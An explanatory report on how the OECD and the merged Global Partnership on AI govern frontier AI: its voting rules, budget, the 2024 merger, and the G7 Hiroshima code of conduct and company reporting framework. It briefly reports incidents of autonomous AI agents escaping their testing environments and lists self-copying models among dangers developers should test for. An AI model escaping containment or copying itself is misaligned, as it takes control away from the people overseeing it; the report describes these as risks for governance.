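# The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as a hub for governing frontier AI

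## The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the work of a hub

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), founded in 1961 and based in Paris, is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. Its staff collect statistics, compare what governments do and help them write common standards, on subjects from tax to chemical safety. The OECD has worked on artificial intelligence since 2016. In July 2024 it merged that work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a younger body that France and Canada had started, and the combined partnership now operates under the GPAI name. It runs the system through which AI companies report on how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed, and it tracks AI incidents worldwide. Those two jobs make it a candidate to become the central place where governments deal with the most capable AI systems.

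### How the OECD decides, and who pays

The Council is the OECD's highest body. It has one representative from each member country and one from the European Union, and the Secretary-General chairs it. The Council decides by consensus, so any member can formally block a proposal, whether it is Iceland or the United States. Ministers meet once a year to set priorities. Most of the work takes place in more than 300 committees and working groups, where national officials negotiate texts and compare experience with support from a Secretariat of more than 3,500 employees. The Digital Policy Committee is responsible for AI and set up a Working Party on AI Governance in 2022.

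The OECD's members pay for this work. According to the OECD's *Member countries budget contributions*, the core budget for 2024 was €229.9 million. All members contribute to it, splitting one part equally and the rest according to the size of their economies. In 2023 the United States paid 18.3%, Japan 8.5%, Germany 7.6% and Iceland 0.6%. Another €122.1 million went to programmes funded separately by the members interested in them. For 2026 the OECD charges countries that belong to the AI partnership but not to the OECD €20,500 each.

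The United States is by far the OECD's largest funder and is home to most of the leading AI developers. A hub for frontier AI would have little to govern without it, but an organisation that needs American money and consent may find it hard to press American companies.

### Recommendations, decisions and treaties

Since 1961 the OECD's members have produced around 460 substantive legal instruments, which differ greatly in force. The explanatory notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out the categories. A decision legally binds every member except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. A recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, though the countries that accept it are expected to do their best to carry it out. An international agreement, commonly called a treaty, binds the states that become parties to it.

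A rule requiring every developer to tell its government about a serious incident within three days could be an OECD recommendation, a decision or a treaty. Governments could cite a recommendation, but ignoring it would not break the law. A decision would oblige members to put the rule into effect at home, though a country with large developers could abstain or block the text altogether. A treaty would bind the countries that joined it, but might take years to negotiate. In all three cases, governments would have to deal with developers under their own laws, as the OECD would not do so itself.

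The OECD's standard on AI is a recommendation, a form of soft law. Soft law consists of agreed standards that carry political weight but create no legal duty to comply.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's AI standard began with a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Officials turned the group's output into a draft in March, and the Council adopted the Recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May 2019. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's then 36 members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

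The Recommendation contains ten principles. Five are for everyone with a stake in AI, above all those who build or run it:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The other five are for governments, which should invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure around it, shape policies that work across borders, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally.

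The safety and accountability principles bear most directly on the most capable systems. Under the safety principle, an AI system should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" safety or security risks. Under the accountability principle, the people and firms behind a system should manage its risks systematically at every phase of its life. The principles often use the qualifier "as appropriate", and neither sets a threshold of danger, a test that a model has to pass, or a deadline for action.

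Members have revised the text twice. In November 2023 they rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In May 2024 they added language on deliberate and accidental misuse, on misinformation and on the environment. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". This provision, which also applies only "as appropriate", is the most interesting in the document for anyone who worries about losing control of advanced AI.

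The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents to the Recommendation, including the European Union, when it announced the 2024 revision. An adherent is a country or bloc that has formally accepted the Recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. The OECD's overview of the Principles still lists 47, but Saudi Arabia adhered in 2025 and became one of ten adherents from outside the OECD's membership, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). There are therefore probably 48 adherents today, and China is not one of them.

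China accepted a version of the text through the G20, a group of large economies that also includes India and Russia. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its principles, G20 leaders endorsed a set of G20 AI Principles based on them. This is the best-known case of an OECD text on AI gaining support outside the OECD.

It is harder to say how much the Principles have influenced governments. In a review for its ministers, the OECD (2024) found that 41 of the 46 countries then adhering had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017. These figures are limited evidence of the Principles' influence, because governments had many other reasons to write AI strategies in those years and national officials supply the entries in the underlying survey. The spread of the OECD's definitions is better evidence. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention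 on AI both adopted its revised definition of an AI system, and the US standards agency NIST used its scheme for classifying AI systems in its own risk framework. Without a shared definition, two regulators cannot tell whether their rules cover the same product.

### The partnership, the Hiroshima Process and the incidents monitor

GPAI started in June 2020 with 15 founding members, as a forum to bring AI researchers and policymakers together. It now has 46 member countries and the European Union, which take part on an equal footing, and it draws on more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. GPAI (2026) listed a wide range of priorities in its summary of a February ministerial meeting in New Delhi, including company reporting, AI agents, live data on computing capacity and AI in agriculture.

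The Hiroshima Process is a G7 initiative that began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the G7 launched a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which those organisations publicly describe how they apply the code. The OECD runs the framework. *Inside AI risk management* is the first in an OECD series analysing what companies submitted under the framework's second version, which dates from May 2026.

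The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its cases from news reports. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting form, so that authorities in different countries can describe the same kind of event in the same way.

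### Why governments want common rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary now. Frontier AI is only a small part of what the OECD's AI officials deal with, because the Principles cover every AI system, even simple spam filters.

One reason for common rules is that AI "knows no borders", as the OECD's *AI principles* page puts it. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others the same day, so a government with strict rules is still affected by lax rules elsewhere. It may also fear that strict rules will drive developers, with their jobs and tax payments, to a neighbouring country. Companies also have an interest in common rules, because answering one set of questions costs them less than answering forty different sets.

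The need for information is more basic. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they usually learn what a model can do before outsiders do. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* starts with recent incidents in which autonomous AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped their testing environments. Such an incident can happen entirely inside one company's computers. If the company tells nobody, its own government may never hear of it, and foreign governments are even less likely to. Other developers also can't check whether their own systems have the same weakness.

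### One central body or many overlapping ones

A single international organisation could, in principle, meet both needs. Developers would have one place to report to, and governments would have one set of definitions and one point of contact. A country that disliked a rule would find it harder to turn to a more lenient forum. But governments might take years to negotiate such an organisation, and if it turned out to be slow, or if a few powerful members captured it, there would be no other body to fall back on.

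The G7, the OECD, several United Nations agencies, a series of AI summits and a number of national AI safety institutes all have a part in governing AI, and none has authority over the rest. Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary on the GPAI merger from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that a network like this is more agile than a central body and harder to capture, and that small groups of like-minded countries can move first and let others follow. Its main example is the Principles. G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 prompted the OECD text of 2019, which became the basis for the G20's. Brookings concedes that the arrangement needs coordination and may bring some incoherence.

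The example is fair but limited. The list that passed so smoothly from the G7 to the OECD to the G20 contained broad values that required little of anyone. The history of the Principles gives little reason to think that a limit on releasing a dangerous model, or a confidential report of a near-accident, would pass between these bodies as easily.

The many bodies involved in AI governance also have to spend time coordinating with one another. In April 2026 the OECD advised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance on how to build on existing efforts and keep different approaches to AI compatible. The Dialogue was a new forum, with its first meeting planned for that July. Submitting this advice seems to be both what the network is meant to do and work that a single body would not need to do.

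A middle course is to build the hub out of an existing organisation. Brookings advised the UN to "use or repurpose an existing body" with a proven record, citing GPAI's early troubles with its structure, funding and mission as a warning. It estimated that any new body would need at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is small compared with the OECD's total budget of €352 million, yet governments still found it hard to commit money to GPAI. GPAI is only one case, so its troubles are weak evidence about new institutions in general. But an established organisation already has staff, a budget, meeting rooms and officials who know one another, so it can begin work while governments would still be negotiating where to base a new one.

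The drawback of relying on the OECD is that it keeps its old membership, voting rule and habits when it takes on a new subject. Because it developed by giving economic advice to rich democracies, it will probably treat frontier AI as a matter for economic advice among them, at least at first. Even Brookings, which warmly welcomed the merger with the Global Partnership on AI, described the new body as a "critical node" in the network, which is a much smaller role than being its centre.

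### What a hub would have to do

The OECD describes its AI Policy Observatory, the website OECD.AI, as "an inclusive hub for public policy on AI". The site is a hub in the sense of a reference source, with a database of national policies that officials can search and compare. A hub for governing frontier AI would instead be an organisation that governments and other bodies rely on for common rules, shared information and coordination, including during a crisis.

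Such an organisation need not do everything with its own staff. It could, for instance, leave model testing to national institutes, provided that it received the results and other governments trusted them. But somebody has to do each of the following jobs, and doing one badly makes others harder, since nobody can assess a risk that developers have not disclosed or enforce a rule that members have not adopted. The descriptions below show how a hub would do each job well.

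1. Take decisions: members settle common rules within months, and change them as the models change, even when one government is reluctant.
2. Obtain information from developers: every company at the frontier answers the same questions, early enough for governments to act, and someone independent can check the answers.
3. Record incidents: serious events reach a shared record quickly and in comparable form, including those that never make the news.
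4. Assess risks: experts with access to the models test them for dangerous capabilities and give governments a clear judgement before release.
5. Secure compliance: a company or country that ignores a rule pays more for doing so than it would have paid to follow it.
6. Bring in the countries that matter: the states that host the leading developers, China as well as the United States, take part, and so do countries that build no frontier models but live with their effects.

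## Setting up the body: how GPAI joined the OECD and how it decides

GPAI's ability to agree on common rules for frontier AI depends largely on the voting rule and budget its members chose in 2024. Most of those choices are explained by the problems GPAI had in its first four years, when it was a separate body with its own rules.

### A climate panel for AI

In June 2018, shortly before the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister Justin Trudeau and France's president Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group on AI. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) described it as a future point of reference for research results and good practice. By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that helped governments agree on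 the facts of climate change, according to Simonite's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (WIRED, 2020).

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published an ambitious mandate for the panel, which would write reports and assessments at its members' request to "guide AI policy development". In May 2019, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out a draft design with an independent secretariat and a yearly meeting at which experts would produce a report. Participating countries would commit to consider and advance the panel's conclusions.

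Canada held the rotating G7 presidency in 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), and France took over in 2019, according to WIRED. Brookings dates both presidencies a year too early in its commentary on the merger. By May 2019, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest in the panel. When G7 leaders met in Biarritz that August, the United States was the only member still withholding support.

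The American objections are still relevant. Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and would duplicate work at the OECD, whose AI principles she approved of because they were not too restrictive. Washington objected even though the panel's advice would not have been binding and the panel would have had no power over companies. The United States, which has the most leading AI developers, therefore preferred the OECD partly because the OECD had asked for so little.

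The United States reversed its position in May 2020, while it held the G7 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, explained the reversal in the Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel*, arguing that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. The G7 ministers agreed to launch the partnership on 28 May, according to the Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020).

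By then France and Canada had already altered the plan. G7 leaders at Biarritz were using the name "Global Partnership" instead of "International Panel" nine months before the United States joined, as a notice from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore shows (FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*). Brookings attributes the change to American membership, saying the Trump administration didn't want the name to echo that of the climate panel. That doesn't quite fit the dates, though the new name may still have been a concession to win Washington over. Macron also announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host the secretariat, which partly answered the complaint about duplication.

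In September 2019 Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, was still telling members of parliament about the original idea of a "GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle", using the French acronym for the UN climate panel, the IPCC. He said it would provide independent expertise from around the world (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès*, 2019).

The 15 founding members announced a more modest plan on 15 June 2020, without the earlier phrase about guiding AI policy. In GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. Experts would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

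### Two centres, little money and an unclear mission

Canada and France kept most of the practical control. The secretariat at the OECD served the member governments, while two centres, in Montréal and Paris, supported the experts. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the Montréal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported the other two. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo. Brookings reports that the other members felt little ownership of the work because they saw the two founders as running it. Even the OECD had no clear way to contribute.

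This arrangement also made GPAI hard to fund. A government can contribute to an international organisation fairly easily, but it can hardly give money to another government's centre. The founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and only slowly realised how much money they needed. Staff came and went, and GPAI lost its early momentum. The experts were volunteers who gave six to eight hours a month and had to find their own travel funding.

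By 2024 each member's share of the secretariat's costs was €54,000 a year, or about €1.6 million in total if all 29 members paid. Brookings estimated that a new international body would need $5 million to $7 million. The real gap was smaller because Canada, France and Japan paid for their centres separately, but GPAI could not plan several years of research on voluntary payments of that size.

Brookings considers confusion over GPAI's mission its most basic fault. Experts joined expecting to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that policy should be left to governments meeting in places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools.

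GPAI's own documents support this. The 2018 mandate was about guiding policy, but the *Terms of Reference* (2022) told the partnership to concentrate on applying AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy" and barred it from working on national defence. Experts who had joined expecting something like a climate panel had some reason to feel misled. A Brookings commentary also blames the confusion for a "dearth of useful outputs", but it strongly favoured the merger and seems to count as useful mainly what governments took up.

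The same terms of reference gave GPAI two strengths that Brookings does not mention. If anyone objected, members could settle most matters by a two-thirds majority, so one government could not block these decisions. The experts also had real power. They held six of the 12 seats on the Steering Committee, and those leading a project decided whether to release its results. Governments chose the themes and approved the projects, but once a project was under way, they could only comment on drafts. Each publication carried a disclaimer stating whose views it contained.

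For frontier AI, the most valuable thing about the early GPAI was probably that a group of experts could have published an awkward finding about a powerful member's companies without that member's consent. But the experts would have needed access to those companies' models to find anything, and GPAI could not give them that.

### From a failed hosting deal to a merger

The merger began, more or less, with an expiring hosting agreement. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent that year trying to negotiate a new one and failed, so they extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. The June 2024 concept note setting out the plan for the merger gives no reason for the failure (GPAI, 2024).

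At their summit in New Delhi in December 2023, GPAI ministers declared that they wanted to strengthen its "unique and independent identity" and welcomed a proposal for a small working group on its future structure. They were not yet publicly considering a merger. Eighteen members initially joined the group, which met five times between January and May 2024.

On 7 March 2024 the working group put two options to the Executive Council, which included officials from every GPAI member. GPAI could keep its structure and have a secretariat outside the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body at that meeting and asked the working group to fill in the details. It required the new body to keep GPAI's identity, include more countries, serve its members and make it easy to work with experts.

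The remaining question was who would control what. On 4 June the Executive Council approved a proposal, provided that the text clarified the role of the expert centres. One member then asked for further clarification on equal footing and on oversight of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement was due to end two days after that deadline. Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July and promised in their declaration that all members would take part "without distinction or disparities" (GPAI, 2024).

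In their Belgrade Declaration of December 2024, ministers confirmed that the body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

Governments agreed on the new institution in six months, which is quick, but they had a fixed deadline, and GPAI's rules would have allowed a two-thirds vote if one member had held out. The partnership they created normally has neither a fixed deadline nor the option of a two-thirds vote.

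### The case for a secretariat outside the OECD

There was a good case for the option the Executive Council turned down. GPAI would have kept its two-thirds votes, and its experts would have kept the right to publish. India, Brazil and the other members outside the OECD would not have depended on a budget that OECD members adopt. A separate body could also have examined the OECD's work on AI, including how it handles what companies report, more independently than the OECD's staff can.

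The case against an outside secretariat was mostly practical. It would have needed a new host, new contracts and probably new staff, and the members had less than four months to arrange these. It would also have needed several times the money they were paying, and the concept note contains no sign that anyone had offered it. The note instead stresses the savings from not running two overlapping secretariats.

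Moving out of the OECD would not have settled GPAI's purpose either, because that option kept the existing governance structure. Unless members had also rewritten the terms of reference, GPAI would still have been barred from developing high-level policy, and the experts' main grievance would have remained.

Given the timing and funding, the members probably chose the only option they could carry out, but that doesn't make it the best design for overseeing frontier AI. Such a body would have needed both the independence of the rejected option and the steady funding of the chosen one, and no option available in March 2024 offered both.

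### The Plenary, the Council and the bodies around them

The Plenary makes most decisions. Delegates from all members meet at least twice a year, in person or online. They agree on the work programme and its budget, approve reports and decide on new members, which have to meet certain conditions. The secretariat sends out documents three weeks before each meeting. Members can also decide in writing between meetings if they all agree.

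The first Plenary took place in November 2024. The second, in June 2025, reviewed progress on the 2025 work plan (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2025). In November 2025, delegates met in Paris to discuss the plan for 2026 (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2025). Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community send observers, who may speak but don't take part in decisions.

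Between meetings, a Steering Group prepares proposals but cannot decide anything itself. The concept note suggested that it meet about once a month. Interested governments, the expert centres and other observers sit on it, and any of them can propose a project.

The GPAI Council, which is separate from the OECD Council, consists of the same members at ministerial level. It gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's work. In the concept note, the Council was expected to meet once a year and issue a statement or declaration at the end, but its meetings have been less regular. It met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, and Slovakia was to host the next meeting in Bratislava in November 2025. Slovakia's plan, set out in the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025), included a "Bratislava Declaration" for ministers to adopt.

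The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no such declaration, and its latest entry is from Belgrade. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, reported on a Bratislava AI Forum on those dates, with a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting about AI in education and an OECD forum on skills. It is not clear what happened to the planned Council meeting. Ministers did meet as the GPAI Council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI summit, more than 14 months after Belgrade. GPAI (2026) published a summary by the two chairs afterwards. In diplomatic practice, chairs issue a summary on their own responsibility, without needing the unanimous agreement that a declaration requires.

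Each pair of chairs has combined a non-OECD country with an OECD member, which is a sensible compromise. India and Slovakia shared the job in late 2024, Serbia and Slovakia shared it in 2025, and Singapore and Korea chaired the 2026 meeting.

The OECD staff who make up the secretariat draft the reports, run the databases and organise the meetings, so they have considerable influence despite having no vote. The expert community, which merged GPAI's experts with the OECD's own network, advises the secretariat. Governments nominate its members, and the secretariat can invite others to balance the disciplines and regions. Members have no fixed terms.

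These changes dealt with the complaint about Canada and France. Their centres, like Japan's, now have one seat each on the Steering Group and attend the Plenary as observers. The central role in producing reports has passed to an international staff that answers to all members.

### What equal footing covers

Bringing in countries that do not belong to the OECD required giving them equal footing. In the concept note, GPAI defined this as making no distinction between members "in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. Senegal has the same say as Germany over the work programme, the approval of a report or the admission of a new member. The OECD also promised to open jobs in the secretariat to nationals of every member country, which matters because the secretariat does most of the writing.

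The promise applies only within the partnership. The OECD Council adopts the OECD's recommendations and its overall budget, and Senegal has no seat there. Brookings welcomed the merger partly because GPAI's work would now have a direct channel into the OECD's soft law. The eight members outside the OECD can help write the analysis behind a new recommendation, but they have no vote on whether to adopt it.

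### How one report gets published

Suppose the partnership wanted to publish a report comparing how developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. The table shows how the report would go through the procedure in the concept note.

| Step | Who acts | Can one member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The topic enters the work programme | Plenary | Yes, because the Plenary decides by consensus |
| The work gets its money | Plenary, then the OECD as part of its overall budget | Yes, but at the OECD stage only an OECD member can |
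| Staff draft an outline with experts | Secretariat | No |
| The outline goes out for comment | Steering Group, then Plenary | Not formally, though staff will hardly ignore a firm objection |
| Staff write the full report | Secretariat, consulting experts | No |
| Members approve and declassify the report | Plenary | Yes, by consensus again |
| The report appears with the GPAI and OECD logos | Secretariat | No |

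The veto over the finished text matters most, because by that stage a government knows exactly which sentences it dislikes and can make its consent conditional on changes. In this example, a passage showing that a well-known company tests poorly would need the agreement of the company's home government. That government might well agree, but the staff know about the veto from the start and may be inclined to write a draft that no government will want to block.

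Consensus also has an advantage, because a report that 46 countries and the European Union have approved is hard for any of them to disown later. A blunt warning about frontier AI from the partnership would carry more weight than the same warning from a group of volunteers, but it is also the kind of text that members are least likely to approve.

The process is easier for databases and events. For a new database, the secretariat presents its proposal to the Steering Group and the Plenary, revises it and shares it for comment before the database goes online. Staff then keep the database up to date and report to the Plenary. For an event, they only need to inform members. Neither procedure requires every member to approve the content, so one government can't formally strike out an entry. This lets GPAI publish data more freely than conclusions, which makes it better placed to record incidents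 than to judge them.

The summary record of the Belgrade meeting shows how consensus shaped a much milder text. Somebody suggested that the declaration mention the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. According to GPAI (2025), the chair left the reference out because the membership "was not fully aligned" on it. Yet five months earlier, in New Delhi, the ministers of the old, smaller GPAI had reaffirmed their commitment to that document. The record does not name the members who objected.

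All delegations in Belgrade then supported the text, but one needed more time for approvals at home. The others had to wait because the declaration would count as adopted only when every delegation had finished its procedures. More encouragingly, one delegation stated in writing how it understood the references to gender and let the text pass. A government can therefore record a reservation in a footnote without blocking the others.

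These disputes were over the wording of a non-binding declaration. They are weak evidence of how members would behave over a rule that imposed real costs on their companies, but there is little reason to expect members to be more flexible then.

### Who pays for the partnership

GPAI's funding now comes mainly from the OECD's core budget for AI. Members outside the OECD pay a yearly fee, which the concept note initially set at €20,000, down from the €54,000 members had been paying for GPAI's secretariat. OECD members no longer pay a separate GPAI contribution. Any member can give extra money for a particular project, and the chair normally pays for the Council meeting. Canada, France and Japan still finance their own centres.

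The lower fee makes it easier for poorer countries to join, but fees at this level add little to the budget. At about €20,000 each, the eight members outside the OECD would together pay about €160,000 a year, perhaps enough to fund one or two officials.

The merger therefore fixed the early GPAI's financial weakness. The staff work for an organisation with regular dues and don't have to wait each year to see who pays. But the members gave up some control in return. The partnership approves its own budget, on the understanding that this forms part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD adopts under its own rules. The member who asked for clarification on budgetary oversight in June 2024 had identified a real problem, because the partnership's members plan its spending on an equal footing, but the OECD's members have the final say on how much money there is.

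GPAI used to be vulnerable to many small contributors failing to pay, but it is now vulnerable to a large contributor objecting to its work. Since the OECD's Council also decides by consensus, a government that disliked the partnership's work on frontier AI could obstruct the work programme, the report and the budget.

### What the experts gave up

The merger ended the confusion over the experts' role, largely by settling it in the governments' favour. Experts advise, the secretariat writes and governments approve, so experts who join today should not expect to make policy. This may well be an improvement for people who were tired of producing reports that no ministry read, because government officials now see the work at several stages and the OECD can turn some of it into standards. Ministers at the Belgrade and New Delhi meetings praised the link between research and policy, but this is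 weak evidence because ministers tend to praise the bodies they chair.

The experts lost the right to release a report on their own authority, as well as their half of the seats on the committee that drew up the work plan. The co-chairs of the expert groups now sit on a Steering Group that can't take decisions, and they have no vote in the Plenary. Governments were meant to respond to the experts' conclusions under the 2019 design, but now they must approve those conclusions before they can appear under the GPAI name.

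The concept note still allows experts to run projects outside the official programme and publish the results under a separate, affiliated label, with different logos to distinguish them from approved GPAI work. Experts have to inform the members through the secretariat, and members then have three weeks to comment. The note does not give a single member a veto at this point, but it doesn't explain what happens if several object strongly.

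The Tokyo centre has already used the "GPAI-Associated" label for an innovation workshop in May 2025, which drew more than 170 people, according to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025). A workshop on innovation is unlikely to upset any government, so it is a poor test of whether experts could use the same route for a critical study of frontier models. They would also have to find the money elsewhere, because the partnership's budget doesn't cover such projects. The obvious places to ask are the three expert centres, which depend on the governments of Canada, France and Japan.

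## Getting companies to report: the Hiroshima reporting framework

When companies answer the Hiroshima questionnaire on the G7's code of conduct, the OECD publishes their answers online in full. Unlike a GPAI report on how developers test their models, a developer's report about itself doesn't need the consent of every GPAI member.

### From the Hiroshima summit to a code of conduct

In May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly, G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to hold talks on it with the OECD and GPAI before the end of the year. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for companies that want to report, quotes the instruction. The leaders suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation, but did not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

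By the time the leaders agreed on the code, on 30 October 2023, those dangers had moved to the front. Digital ministers endorsed the code on 1 December as part of a wider package, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* mainly concerns companies, though universities and public bodies may also endorse it. It asks them to take 11 actions:

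1. Look for risks, test for them and reduce them throughout development, including before release.
2. Keep looking for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Tell the public what a system can and cannot do, and what people should and should not use it for.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
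5. Adopt policies for managing risk, follow them and publish them.
6. Protect models and data against hackers, intruders and disloyal staff.
7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Put research and money into making AI safer.
9. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change, disease and poor education.
10. Help write international technical standards and use them.
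11. Check the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action matters most for frontier AI because it lists the dangers that developers should test for. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Under the code, developers should use independent outside testers as well as their own staff. These provisions are far more specific than the OECD AI Principles.

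The code is much vaguer about what should happen after a bad test result. It calls systems that pose substantial risks to safety "not acceptable", but it doesn't define a substantial risk or specify who decides. Developers need only consider the listed dangers "as appropriate". The G7 presented the code as guidance to use while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

### Why the G7 turned to the OECD

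The G7 has no permanent secretariat. A different member takes over the presidency each year, and its officials organise the meetings. Four presidencies have already handled the Hiroshima Process. Japan produced the code, Italy started the monitoring in 2024, Canada hosted the December 2025 meeting at which ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand, and France hosted the launch of the second version in May 2026. An annual company questionnaire needs staff who run the website, answer questions and remember what happened last time, and a one-year presidency can't provide them.

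The OECD was the obvious choice because all the G7 countries belong to it, the code builds on its AI Principles, and the G7 had promised in the code to consult the OECD and GPAI about monitoring. GPAI could hardly take on the job itself, since its Executive Council had opted for the merger only eight days before G7 ministers met in Trento on 15 March 2024.

*Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), records that the ministers wanted tools for "monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that commit to it voluntarily. Monitoring usually means that someone outside a company watches what it does. The framework asks companies to describe their own conduct, which is a much weaker check.

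The G7 also kept control of the content. Its digital working group oversaw the drafting, and its members agreed on the questionnaire and the basic operating rules at the end of 2024. The OECD's staff would probably need the G7 governments' consent to start checking companies' answers. GPAI's other members can ask for changes to the framework but do not really control it.

### The pilot and the first questionnaire

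Between 9 July and 6 September 2024, 20 organisations tested a draft of the reporting framework. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, universities and specialist AI auditing firms. They came from the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. None came from the other two G7 members, France and Italy, even though Italy was running the project as G7 president. After the pilot, the OECD planned to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, remove duplication and build an online form.

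The framework opened on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first reporting deadline was 15 April, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. Twelve of the 13 companies had published reports online by 23 April, and Amazon published its report at the end of October.

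The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, has 39 questions in seven sections. Eight are about identifying risks, eight about managing them and keeping systems secure, five about transparency, and eight about internal governance and incidents. The other ten cover labels for AI content, research, and benefits to society. Companies could answer nearly all 39 questions at any length.

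The most useful questions for frontier AI concern testing, outside experts and security. One is how the organisation tests a system "to evaluate the model's/system's fitness for moving beyond the development stage". A good answer would explain what kind of result stops a release. Another concerns the use of "external independent expertise" for "the identification, assessment, and evaluation of risks". A third is how the organisation protects its secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

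The questionnaire has two large gaps. It leaves out most of the dangers in the code's first action, so a company could answer all 39 questions without mentioning biological weapons or self-copying models. It also asks mainly about procedures and rarely about events. A company has to explain how it shares information about incidents, but it doesn't have to list them. It also doesn't have to say which models it is training or what its latest tests found, which a government would most want to know before a release.

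### Who can report

According to the rules on the OECD's reporting website, an organisation can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. Infosys, a large Indian IT company, can report because India belongs to GPAI, though not to the OECD.

A developer based in China cannot take part, because China meets none of the three conditions. On 30 November 2026 the OECD list had 60 reports, none of them from China. The rules don't define "based", so a Chinese company might be able to report through a subsidiary in Singapore, but none seems to have tried.

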